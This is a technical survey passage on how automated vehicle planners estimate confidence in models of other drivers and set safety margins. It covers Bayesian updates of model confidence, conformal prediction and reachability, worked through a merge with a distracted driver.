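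Waymo's comparison group is the average human driver in the areas where it operates, which includes people who are drunk, speeding or reading a phone. An automated car does none of these things, which probably explains part of its advantage. It could therefore predict other drivers less well than an attentive person does and still crash far less often than average. A comparison with the NIEON model, which represents an attentive, unimpaired driver, would be more demanding, but that model exists only in simulation and has no crash record.

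Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's data page compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars merge ahead of a faster driver on a freeway. Waymo suspended freeway driving throughout the US in November 2026, after several of its cars entered active construction zones in California.

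## Trusting the model less when its predictions miss

Zoox traced its Las Vegas collision to an overconfident prediction by its software. A planner can check its confidence during a drive by comparing each driver's behaviour with the agent model's predictions. If the predictions keep missing, the planner can widen them, switch to another model or adopt a fallback. But the misses have to come early enough for the car to act on them.

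### Keeping a running estimate of confidence

Several later methods build on the drone planner that Fisac and colleagues described in 2018. Its model of a walking person uses the noisy choice rule, with β as the measure of model confidence. The planner does not settle on one value of β. It gives a probability to each of about ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates them after every observed movement by Bayes' rule:

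b′(β) ∝ P(observed action | β) × b(β)

Here b(β) is the probability of a value of β before the observation, and b′(β) is its probability afterwards. A high β means that the person will almost always take the action the model rates best, so observing a badly rated action greatly lowers the probability of a high β. After several such actions, most of the probability is on low values of β.

A model can work well for a while and then stop working, for instance when the person changes their mind about where to go. The planner therefore makes the probabilities slightly more equal between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

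The planner next predicts where the person will be. For each β, the choice rule gives the probabilities of the person's next movement, and applying it again from every place the person might reach gives the probabilities for the step after that. The planner averages these forecasts, weighting each by the current probability of its β. The averaged forecast is narrow when confidence in the model is high and wide when it is low. The planner then discards any candidate path on which the collision probability exceeds 1 percent at any point.

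This limit applies to each moment separately, and Fisac and colleagues use the risk at the most dangerous moment as their estimate for the whole path. This estimate can be too low. For example, a path with ten moments, each with an independent risk of 0.9 percent, would be within the limit even though its total risk is 8.6 percent. Risks at neighbouring moments usually overlap, so the error is usually smaller than this, and the researchers rely on frequent replanning to correct the rest.

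### The test with 16 walkers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and tested a simulated drone on the recordings. They compared the adaptive planner with two planners that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 (almost no confidence) and one at 10 (high confidence). They measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal included in the model, and all three planners did about equally well. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The adaptive planner nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the two fixed planners, which came closer to the person. In the third, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which the model did not include as a goal. The planners kept similar distances from the person,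 but the adaptive one was several seconds faster than the others.

Surprisingly, the planner with almost no confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one did. This may be because a person who picks a new random direction at every step doesn't get far in any direction, so a forecast with β near zero spreads slowly.

The model assumed that people do not react to the drone, and the people in the recordings could not react to it. Fisac and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for a light drone that tries to stay out of people's way. It is a poor assumption for a merge, where the car's planner has to predict whether the driver behind will brake.

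### Two surprises in a merge

Suppose the automated car has moved in front of a driver who can either brake, with value 0, or keep speed, with value −2. The planner starts with a probability of 0.95 on β = 2 and 0.05 on β = 0. With β = 2, the driver keeps speed with probability e⁻⁴ / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.018. With β = 0, the probability is 0.5. If the driver keeps speed, the planner calculates:

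P(β = 0) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.018) ≈ 0.59

A second "keep speed" raises this to 0.98, so two observations are enough to destroy almost all confidence in the model.

Fading allows this quick a change even when the driver has a good record. Suppose the driver had faced the same choice 20 times and braked every time. Without fading, the odds in favour of β = 2 would have grown from 19:1 to about 14 million:1, and the driver would have to keep speed five times before β = 0 became more likely. If fading stops the probability of β = 0 from falling below 1 percent, twice is enough. But two chance lapses or two bad measurements would then have the same effect.

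A planner that has lost confidence in its model, with β = 0, gives "keep speed" a probability of one half, but a driver reading a phone keeps speed nearly every time. The planner could instead use an explicit distracted type, who keeps speed with probability 0.98, as its alternative to β = 2. The table compares the two versions, both starting from 0.05.

| Times the driver has kept speed | P(β = 0) | Predicted chance of keeping speed next | P(distracted type) | Predicted chance of keeping speed next |
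|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 4% | 0.05 | 7% |
| One | 0.59 | 30% | 0.74 | 73% |
| Two | 0.98 | 49% | 0.99 | 97% |

The difference grows over several steps because the forecast draws a new action each time. A driver with β = 0 has a 3 percent chance of keeping speed five times in a row, compared with 90 percent for the distracted type.

In the merge with a 15 m gap, suppose a driver with β = 0 chooses between holding speed and braking at 3 m/s² every tenth of a second. The choices average to braking at about 1.5 m/s², so the driver closes about 8.3 m of the gap and stays well clear of the car. The predicted chance of a crash is below 1 percent, so the merge would pass the drone's collision limit even with no confidence left in the model. But a distracted driver who takes 2.5 s to brake would hit the car.

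Fisac and colleagues suggest that a planner could estimate β together with a driver's type, such as distracted, cautious or aggressive. Low values of β would then cover behaviour that none of the types describes. If the distracted type and β = 0 each start with a probability of 2.5 percent, two observations of "keep speed" raise the distracted type to 79 percent and β = 0 to 20 percent. Designers still have to think of each type in advance and decide how long its behaviour lasts.

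### Guarding against what the driver might keep doing

Random choices no longer average out if the planner guards against a driver who holds one action throughout. It can do this with a reachable set, all the positions another vehicle could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its motion. The planner's confidence in its model determines how wide those limits are.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the leader-follower game. The system estimates β and whether the driver is leading or following. It discards paths that the driver is very unlikely to take, and guards against steering and acceleration up to the most extreme values in the remaining paths. When confidence is low, it discards hardly any paths, so it guards against almost everything the other vehicle can physically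 do. A safety controller overrides the planner whenever the car reaches a state from which behaviour within these limits could force a collision.

The researchers simulated 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver in two settings. The first kind followed the game-theoretic model, the second followed it with errors, and the third was distracted and drove with constant controls. The table gives the override rate, which measures how many time steps of a run the safety controller was in control.

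| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, with confidence estimate | Highway, full worst case | Highway, with confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision, although 20 runs without a collision can only rule out rates above about 14 percent. The confidence estimate removed most of the overrides for drivers who fitted the model and almost none for the distracted driver. When Tian and colleagues kept the game but removed the confidence estimate, a quarter of the roundabout encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision.

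They also tried a version that estimated confidence in a model where drivers ignore the car, like the people in the drone study. When an attentive driver made room, that counted as a prediction error. Confidence stayed low, and the override rate with a driver who followed the game was 24.7, about the same as under the full worst case.

These results support lowering confidence in the model, but the distracted driver was easy to detect. The driver's controls were constant from the start of the encounter, which gave clear and lasting evidence that the model's predictions were wrong. The simulations did not include a driver who behaved normally at first and then looked down as the car merged.

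*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extended the approach to a black-box predictor, the neural network Trajectron++. The network predicts a mean and a spread for another driver's steering and acceleration. When the driver's actions miss the prediction, the planner divides the variance by a confidence value between 0.03 and 1, which can make the standard deviation almost six times as large. It then computes a reachable set from the middle part of the widened distribution.

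They tested this on two recorded scenes in which the network predicted badly. In one, a stationary car in the right-hand lane made a U-turn across the path of an automated car travelling at 21 m/s (76 km/h). With the confidence estimate, the planner detected the conflict 52 m before the stop line and braked at a moderate 4.2 m/s². Without it, the planner detected the conflict only 10 m before the line and crashed despite braking at its 10 m/s² limit, because the car needs 22 m to stop at that rate.

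In the other scene, a driver pulled away from a stop sign while the surrounding cars did not move. The network, which takes neighbouring vehicles into account, predicted that this car would stay too. The planner detected the conflict at 48 m with the confidence estimate and at 6 m without it.

Nakamura and Bansal chose the lowest confidence value by hand so that the car drove safely in these same two scenes. They did not measure how often the system would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Their reachable sets are also far from a worst case, because the planner keeps only the central 7.5 percent of the distribution. Even at the lowest confidence, the limits lie only about half of the network's original standard deviation either side of the mean. If that standard deviation were correct, a driver's acceleration would fall outside the limits more than half the time.

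### Switching to another predictor

Instead of widening a poor prediction, the planner can replace it. In the 2021 experiments with new roundabout exits, new maps and noisy positions, Sun and colleagues tried to detect when the neural network was failing and to use the reward-based model in those cases. They compared several kinds of check:

- An ensemble check looked for disagreement among five networks.
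- A familiarity check used a network trained to tell recorded movements from artificial ones.
- A classifier learned from the predictor's past errors to recognise a bad prediction.
- An online check compared the prediction with the driver's next 5 or 30 movements.

The table gives the range across experiments of how often each check correctly identified whether the network's error would be high.

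| Check | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 79–82% | 82–83% |
| Familiarity | 72–75% | 85–87% |
| Classifier | 85–93% | 85–99% |
| Online, 5 steps | 52–75% | 85–95% |
| Online, 30 steps | 100% | 100% |

The 30-step check's perfect score means little, because the check had already observed all 30 steps that the network was predicting. With 5 steps, the check was at worst barely better than chance on familiar data. The network is usually right on familiar data, so most of the check's mistakes there were probably false alarms. These did little harm in this experiment because the reward-based model also predicted familiar traffic reasonably well.

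The classifier gave the best combination of speed and accuracy, since it needs no new observations. At the new roundabout exits, using its output to switch between the two models gave an average error of 0.68 m, compared with 2.96 m for the network alone and 0.80 m for the reward-based model alone. The classifier had learned to detect problems such as a predicted path that left the road or ran a stop sign. Sun and colleagues recommend using the online check as a backup alongside a faster one.

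The classifier would probably miss a distracted driver. The prediction that the driver behind will brake for a merging car looks reasonable, and it is wrong only because this driver isn't paying attention. Switching to the reward-based model wouldn't help, since that model assumes even more firmly that the driver will respond. The experiments measured prediction error but not its effect on a planner. The 2026 results from *ControlledShifts* suggest that newer predictors still need such checks.

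### Disagreement among networks

Of all the checks, the ensemble did worst on changed data, often because all five networks made the same mistake. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), by contrast, Filos, Tigas and colleagues used disagreement between networks both to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose a plan. They trained several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver is to follow a given plan. If the estimates for a plan vary widely, the scene is probably unlike the training data.

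Their planner can then choose the plan whose lowest score from any network is highest. In their illustration, one network gives its top score of 0.6 to a plan that would end in disaster, but another gives that plan only 0.2. A safe plan scores at least 0.3 with every network, so the planner picks it. When the networks disagree too much for any plan to look safe, a variant of the method asks a human expert what to do and learns from the answer. Filos and colleagues report that their methods outperformed all the baselines on unfamiliar driving tasks they designed.

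The two studies may have reached different conclusions because they measured different things. Filos and colleagues compared scores for the car's own plan. Sun and colleagues compared the final positions that networks predicted for another vehicle, and found that the results depended strongly on the measure. Both measures have the same weakness in the merge. A driver reading a phone can produce the same input to the networks as an attentive driver, so nothing in the input would make the networks disagree.

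### Testing whether any of the models is right

A planner with explicit driver types can be confident and wrong even after many observations. Suppose it has two equally likely types, an attentive driver who keeps speed instead of braking 2 percent of the time and a hesitant one who does so 10 percent of the time. A driver reading a phone then keeps speed three times. The planner now assigns a 99 percent probability to the hesitant type, and still predicts a 90 percent chance of braking. A hesitant driver would keep speed in all three encounters with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, which is a good reason to doubt both types, but Bayes' rule only compares the types with each other.

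*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a test from 2015 of whether a single model could have produced the observed behaviour. At each step, the program samples actions from the model, given the same history of events, and scores the real and sampled actions by how well they fit the model's probabilities. If the real score would be very unusual for actions that came from the model, the program rejects the model, and the planner can switch to a cautious default.

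In 1,000 simulated interactions between agents that acted at random, the test was right at nearly every step with most combinations of scores. One score failed when used alone because it compared only the overall frequency of each action with the average the model predicted, and these agents were indistinguishable on average. A driver who brakes as often as predicted but at the wrong moments could pass such a check.

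The test was less reliable with agents that adapted to each other in simple two-player games. It usually accepted correct models, but it often failed to reject wrong ones because the other agent's actions never brought out the behaviour that the model got wrong. Rejection improved when the other agent acted at random, which exposed more of that behaviour. The merge has the same problem. If a model is wrong only about how a driver reacts to a car cutting in, watching that driver follow at a steady distance will never reveal the error. The merging car would have to do something that prompts a reaction.

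*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) shows that a planner with the wrong set of types can enter an endless cycle in which it always expects its current actions to complete the task, when only other actions would. The car that never learned to merge in the simulation by Swamy and colleagues was in a similar position.

These interactions lasted 10,000 steps each, and the simulated agents kept the same behaviour throughout. A merge lasts a few seconds, and a driver can look down or back up in that time. The approach may therefore be more useful for finding faults in a model across many recorded encounters than for protecting the car in a single encounter.

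### How much time the car has

In the merge example, even an attentive driver keeps the same speed for the first second after the car moves over, so not braking is evidence of distraction only after that. If the model ignored response time, the planner would lose confidence in its predictions for every driver.

Suppose that on detecting a late response, the car accelerates at 2 m/s². If the driver never brakes, the gap shrinks by 6.25 m before the car matches the driver's speed. The gap starts at 15 m and closes at 5 m/s, so the car must begin to accelerate within 1.75 s of the merge to avoid a collision. That leaves 0.75 s to collect evidence.

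With one observation every half second, the driver's failure to brake would count only once in that time, raising the probability of β = 0 to 0.59 in the earlier update. At ten steps per second, a 5-step online check takes half a second and would fit, but a 30-step check takes three seconds, and by then a driver who had not braked would just have reached the car. If the alarm came at 2.0 s, accelerating would still avoid a driver who started braking at 2.5 s, but a driver who kept looking down would hit the car at about 2.2 m/s.

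Designers can speed up detection by requiring less evidence for an alarm, but late responses are so rare that even a good check would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 2 drivers in 1,000 respond too late, and the check catches 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of attentive drivers. In 1,000 merges, it would raise about two correct alarms and 100 false ones. Repeating the check several times a second would add more false alarms.

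How much those alarms matter depends on what the car does next. Accelerating gently in front of an attentive driver does little harm, but braking hard could cause the collision the planner was trying to avoid, as it did when Zoox vehicles mispredicted motorcyclists.

### Errors that change the plan

Many false alarms come from real prediction errors that don't change what the car should do. If the driver behind responds after one second but brakes at 2 m/s² instead of the predicted 3 m/s², the final gap is 3.75 m instead of 5.8 m. The error could lower β, but the merge is still safe and the planner does not need to change its plan. A more selective check would rescore the plans using the behaviour just observed and react only if a different plan scored best.

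*Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* came close to this in 2021, although its aim was to save computing time. The planner has three agent models. The cheapest assumes constant speed, the next assumes that the driver plans around a car moving at constant speed, and the most expensive is the best response of the leader-follower game. The planner changes to a more expensive model when

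estimated gain in the car's reward > λ × extra computing time

where the designer chooses λ, the price of computing time. To estimate the gain cheaply, the method approximates how a different prediction, or the car's influence on the driver, would change the car's next action and its reward. A large prediction error therefore has no effect if it would leave the car's action almost unchanged.

In a simulated bottleneck where one of two cars had to give way, a planner with a high λ used the model that needed more computation only when the constant-speed model was leading it towards a collision. Its reward was close to that of a planner that always used the more demanding model. In a merge, however, a high λ made the planner slower to adopt the model that predicted yielding, and the car took longer to get into the lane. The estimate looks only one step ahead, so it can miss errors whose consequences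 appear later, as they often do when a driver fails to brake.

The method also assumes that models that need more computation lead to better plans on average. The constant-speed model is accurate for a driver reading a phone, and switching to the best-response model would bring back the false prediction that the driver will brake.

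## Safety margins set from past prediction errors

A check that runs during a merge may detect another driver's late response only when the car can no longer avoid a collision. Engineers can instead set a safety margin before the car drives, based on the agent model's past prediction errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the size of this margin. It works with any agent model, including a black-box predictor, and assumes no particular error distribution.

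### From 99 errors to a margin

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner around this method. The engineers first set aside recorded encounters that they did not use to fit the agent model. They run the model on each one, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and sort the resulting errors from smallest to largest. With K errors, the margin is the error with this rank:

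rank = (K + 1) × (1 − permitted miss rate), rounded up

With 99 errors and a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. The planner adds this margin to its usual safety distance from every predicted position.

This works because, if the next encounter's error and the 99 past errors all arise under the same conditions, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the margin. Formally, the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of observing them. Independent encounters with drivers from one unchanging population meet this requirement.

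A lower miss rate requires more data. The break-even rate in the merge example is 1 late response in 1,001. To set a margin for that rate, engineers need at least 1,000 past prediction errors. With exactly 1,000, the margin equals the largest error.

### What the guarantee covers

Statisticians call the share of encounters in which the other road user stays within the margin its coverage. The guaranteed 90 percent coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters that the engineers might have recorded. The coverage of any one margin varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set could easily give a margin with only 85 percent coverage. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence in their particular margin need more data, about 3,000 merges for a miss rate of 1 in 1,001.

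A planner relies on predictions for many future time steps, and a miss (an error larger than the safety margin) at any of them could lead to a collision. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. For a 5 percent rate over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 recorded encounters. This allows for the worst case, in which misses at different steps never occur in the same encounter. In practice they often do, so the margins are wider than necessary. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the predictions stayed within their margins throughout 498 of 500 test encounters, or 99.6 percent, against a target of 95 percent.

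Lindemann and colleagues also tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. The car broke its safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, within the permitted 5. The researchers had too few recordings to calculate margins for all 60 steps of a run, so they used margins for 30. They also let the planner relax its safety limit slightly when it would otherwise have found no plan. The guarantee therefore did not strictly apply to these runs.

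The proof also requires that the planner can find, at every step, a plan that respects the margins, and that the car's movements do not change how other road users behave. Lindemann and colleagues consider the second condition approximately true for a car that drives conservatively among pedestrians, but it does not hold for a merge.

### How a margin can miss every distracted driver

Suppose the engineers record 99 merges like the one on the motorway, and 5 of the drivers are distracted. The agent model predicts that each driver will close 9.2 m of the gap, but the distracted drivers, who take 2.5 s to respond, would close 7.5 m more. If the model is never wrong by more than 1.5 m about attentive drivers, the five largest errors are all for distracted drivers. The 90th smallest error is then for an attentive driver and might be 1 m. With that error as its margin, the car allows for 10.2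 m of closing and accepts the 15 m gap, so every distracted driver hits the car.

The margin can achieve its 90 percent coverage even if it misses every distracted driver. If 5 percent of drivers are distracted, it only has to cover 0.90 / 0.95, or about 94.7 percent, of the others. Under this guarantee, an attentive driver who exceeds the margin by 10 cm counts the same as a distracted driver who crashes into the car.

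Lowering the permitted miss rate to 5 percent sharply raises the margin to 7.5 m, the 95th smallest error, so the car needs a gap of at least 16.7 m. It now rejects the 15 m gap for every driver, although 95 percent of them would have braked in time. Because the planner uses one margin for everyone, it has to treat all drivers as attentive or all as distracted.

Coverage also falls if distraction becomes more common. With 20 percent of drivers distracted, the 1 m margin would cover 0.80 × 0.947, or about 76 percent. A margin calibrated on attentive drivers alone would cover only 90 percent of them, so overall coverage would be 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 percent. The engineers could not detect the drop from their calculation, because the 99 errors come from the population before distraction became more common.

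### Adapting the margin during a drive

One repair is to update the permitted miss rate while the car drives. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use this rule after each prediction:

new rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the other agent left the margin and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, and nine hits bring it back. The planner then uses its list of recent errors to find the margin for the new rate. If the list holds 30 errors, a single miss moves the margin from the third-largest error to the largest. After a second miss in a row, the required margin is larger than any recorded error, and Dixit and colleagues substitute the largest error that is physically possible.

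This method does not require exchangeable errors, but it guarantees the target coverage only on average over time, minus an allowance that shrinks as the drive gets longer. For the values above, the allowance after T steps is 3/T. A merge of 2.5 s at ten steps per second has 25 steps, so the guaranteed average is 90 − 12 = 78 percent, and all the misses could come when the other driver should be braking. The proof also covers only predictions one step ahead. The planner can check a two-second prediction only after two seconds, but in the merge the car must start to accelerate within 1.75 s if the driver behind never brakes.

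A distracted driver is a particularly bad case for this rule. While the automated car stays in its own lane, the driver holds a steady speed, and the predictions are right. Twenty correct predictions in a row would raise the permitted rate from 0.10 to 0.20 and shrink the margin just before the car moves over.

Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. With their method and a permitted failure rate of 2.5 percent, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2 percent of the cases in which it could find a plan, compared with 100 percent for two other ways of setting the margin. It passed much closer to the frisbee than with the other two, so its margins wasted less space. But it could find a plan only 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 and 97.1 percent for the others. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden jumps in the margin when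 γ is too large. An automated car would need a fallback for when it can't find a plan. The test is also weak evidence about traffic, because a frisbee doesn't respond to the drone the way other drivers respond to a car.

### Widening the margin for a limited shift

Engineers can also widen the margin in advance by assuming a limit on how much behaviour will change. In one version, called robust conformal prediction, they assume that up to a share ρ of drivers may change their behaviour in any way, and that the errors for the rest may grow by at most ε metres. The planner then sets the margin to a higher-ranked error plus ε. With 99 errors, a 10 percent miss rate and ρ = 5 percent, the margin goes from the 90th smallest error to the 96th smallest plus ε.

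In the merge example, the 96th smallest error is 7.5 m. A margin of this size would protect the car from distracted drivers, but the car would refuse the 15 m gap whether the other driver is attentive or distracted. If the distracted share rises from 5 to 20 percent, 15 percent of drivers have changed. This exceeds the 10 percent that the margin may miss, so no finite margin can guarantee 90 percent coverage.

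If engineers know how the population has changed, they can reweight the old errors instead of preparing for every possible change. When the distracted share rises from 5 to 20 percent, each recorded error from a distracted driver gets a weight of 4 (0.20 / 0.05), and each error from an attentive driver gets a weight of 0.84 (0.80 / 0.95). Distracted drivers then make up 20 percent of the total weight, and a 90 percent margin has to cover about half of them. They all have the same error in this example, so the margin covers them all.

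Both methods need information that is hard to get: the first needs a limit on how much conditions change, and the second needs the exact ratio between old and new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities has limited the use of conformal methods under distribution shift, especially for data with many dimensions. A predictor's input has many dimensions because it includes several seconds of movement for every nearby vehicle. For distraction, engineers would also need to know which drivers in the old recordings were distracted.

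### Separate margins for separate groups

Calibrating each group of drivers separately avoids the problem of averaging across groups. With 99 errors from each group, the planner would have a margin of about 1 m for attentive drivers and 7.5 m for distracted ones, each with 90 percent coverage. A change in the share of distracted drivers would no longer matter, because each margin depends only on behaviour within its group. If 5 percent of drivers are distracted, the engineers would have to record about 2,000 merges to get 99 distracted drivers.

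The planner must know which group a driver belongs to before it chooses the margin. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, calibrate a separate margin for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial, in a cooperating team. A robot's class is known and does not change. Some groups in traffic, such as buses, are also easy to recognise.

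A car cannot directly observe whether a driver is attentive, and a driver's attention can change within a second. Suppose 5 percent of drivers are distracted, and the car's cameras detect half of them and never mistake an attentive driver for a distracted one. About 2.6 percent of the drivers the planner treats as attentive would still be distracted, and a margin with 90 percent coverage could be too small for all of them. Calibrating separately for attentive and distracted drivers would then protect the car only from the distracted drivers it can detect.

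### When the margin changes how others drive

Changing the safety margin can invalidate the prediction errors used to calculate it, even if the population of drivers stays the same. A car that keeps a greater distance takes different paths, and other drivers respond to them, so errors measured under the old margin no longer reflect how those drivers behave. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift and address it by calibrating repeatedly.

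In each round, the method runs the planner with its current margins, records the new prediction errors and calculates new margins from them. It then moves the margins most of the way to the new values, and stops when they hardly change. Suppose predictions are wrong by 2 m when the car keeps no margin, and each metre of margin adds 0.5 m to the error. If the planner adopted each new margin in full, successive margins would be 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 m, approaching 4 m, where the margin equals the error. If each metre of margin added more than a metre of error, the margins would grow without limit. The proof that the method converges therefore assumes that behaviour changes less than the margin does.

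Binny and Dixit tested this in simulation with agents that started on a circle and crossed paths to reach goals on roughly the opposite side. They compared four planners over 200 test runs. The first used no margin. The second calculated its margins once, from 1,000 recorded runs, as Lindemann and colleagues did. The third spread the same 1,000 runs over four rounds, and the fourth also retrained the predictor in each round. In the two-agent test, only one agent used margins, and the permitted miss rate was 15 percent. In the three-agent test, all the agents used margins, and the permitted rate was 10 percent. A run counted as a success if the agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and no agents collided.

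| Planner | Two agents: collisions | Misses (limit 15%) | Success | Three agents: collisions | Misses (limit 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated in rounds | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| In rounds, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

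With two agents, margins calibrated only once were far too wide, and the agents sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three agents, the margins were too narrow, and the misses were four times the limit. Changes in how the other agents moved probably explain the difference. When a single agent kept its distance, the other followed a straighter path than before and became easier to predict. When all three kept their distance, they made much larger detours, which were new to the predictor. A designer who calibrates once can't easily tell in advance whether the margins will be too wide or too narrow.

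The case for repeated calibration is weaker than these failures suggest. In the test with two agents, one-off calibration was at least as safe, with one collision in 200 runs (0.5 percent) against three (1.5 percent) for repeated calibration. With three agents, calibrating in rounds brought the miss rate close to the limit but did not improve the success rate, so most of the gain seems to come from retraining the predictor. When Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point without retraining, the three agents' margins began to change again. The improvement of up to 9.6 percent in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the success rate from 88.5 to 97.0 percent.

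All of these agents were planners of the same type, which always noticed each other. A mix of attentive and distracted people might not settle into a stable pattern, and even if it did, a single margin could still fail to cover the distracted drivers. The guarantee also applies only once the margins have converged. The first round uses no margin, and 42.5 percent of its two-agent runs ended in a collision, so developers could not run that round on a public road.

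Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. Their car starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, for instance 2 m around a pedestrian's predicted path. After recording how pedestrians behave, it may reduce the margin, but it first adds an allowance for how they might react to the new plan:

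next margin = calibrated margin + largest possible change in the pedestrian's path

The extra margin is proportional to how much the car's plan changes. The researchers tested the method in two case studies, one with a car and a pedestrian and one with a quadcopter.

To calculate the allowance, engineers need a limit on how strongly people react to the car. This limit can become very loose over several seconds. If a small difference in a person's position could grow by 10 percent at each step, it would be almost seven times as large after 20 steps. The method also assumes that reactions change gradually with the car's plan, but a driver's reaction to a merge can change suddenly. A slightly smaller gap may make the driver speed up to close it instead of braking to let the car in. Cherenson and Panagou use a similar allowance for their robot teams, where it is more realistic because the designers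 know the software controlling every robot.

### Generating errors for new conditions

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address shifts that come from outside, such as a change in traffic density or visibility. They assume the car can observe some quantity that tracks the change. They train a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates new data resembling its training data, on prediction errors recorded at several values of this quantity. On the road, the car measures the current value, generates several hundred errors to match it, and uses a high quantile of them as its margin. It then widens the margin using robust conformal prediction, because the generated errors will not match real ones exactly.

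The researchers tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where the automated vehicle had to get past two moving agents. They created ten altered environments in which the agents headed progressively further across the corridor. Five of these supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were new to it. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The target coverage was 90 percent, and the comparison included four planners:

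- The first kept the margin calculated for the original environment.
- The second used generated errors without widening the margin.
- The third widened the margin by an estimate of the mismatch based on some data from the test conditions.
- The fourth widened it by a mathematical bound on the diffusion model's error.

When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, the first planner often broke the safety limit, and the second sometimes did. Replanning at every step prevented many of these failures, even where prediction errors exceeded the margins too often. The two planners with widened margins maintained the target coverage and had almost no safety violations in any of the ten environments, including the five new ones. The second planner's failures suggest that generated errors alone are not enough to set the margins, even when they match the current conditions fairly well.

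Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, the total stayed below half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. But their simulation used time steps of an eighth of a second, so a planner that took close to half a second would fall several steps behind.

The new environments also lay between or close to those in the training data, and sideways speed was an almost direct measure of what had changed. A car has no such measure of another driver's distraction. It could observe the type of road or the time of day and generate errors for the share of distracted drivers typical of those conditions. This would correct the margin for the population as a whole, but a driver reading a phone would still get the same margin as an attentive driver on the same road. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by other agents'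 reactions to the car for future work.

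## Planning for the worst the other driver could do

A planner that guards against everything the other car could physically do doesn't have to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones. It needs limits on how hard the other car can accelerate, brake and steer, but no prediction of what the driver will choose to do.

### Everywhere the other car could go

The other car's reachable set, worked out forwards from its present position, grows quickly. In the merge example, suppose the driver behind, travelling at 25 m/s, might do anything from braking at 8 m/s² to accelerating at 1 m/s². After t seconds, the car could be anywhere on a stretch of road with this length in metres:

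½ × (8 + 1) × t² = 4.5t²

This is about 1 m after half a second, 4.5 m after one second and 40 m after three. If the planner has to stay clear of the whole set, it cannot plan to hold 20 m/s after merging, because the driver behind might catch up. If the car accelerated steadily, it would need more than about 1.8 m/s², even though most drivers would brake and make that acceleration unnecessary.

Designers usually limit the growth of the set by using a short prediction horizon. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) describes a system for city driving below 35 mph (56 km/h) with a horizon of half a second. Over that horizon, the merge looks safe whoever is behind, because the driver can close less than 3 m of the gap.

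### The pursuit-evasion calculation

The forward set is too pessimistic because it ignores the car's ability to react later. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability includes that ability by treating the encounter as a game of pursuit and evasion, in which the other driver tries to cause a collision and the car tries to prevent one. For every combination of positions, headings and speeds, the calculation finds a value V, the smallest distance there will ever be between the two cars if both sides play perfectly. In discrete steps, the rule is:

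V(now) = the smaller of (a) the distance now and (b) max over the car's actions of min over the driver's actions of V(next step)

Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the driver has the advantage of choosing after seeing the car's action. The computer first sets V to the current distance in every situation, then applies the rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. The situations where V is zero or less make up the unsafe set, also called the backward reachable set. From any of them, a driver who wanted a collision could force one.

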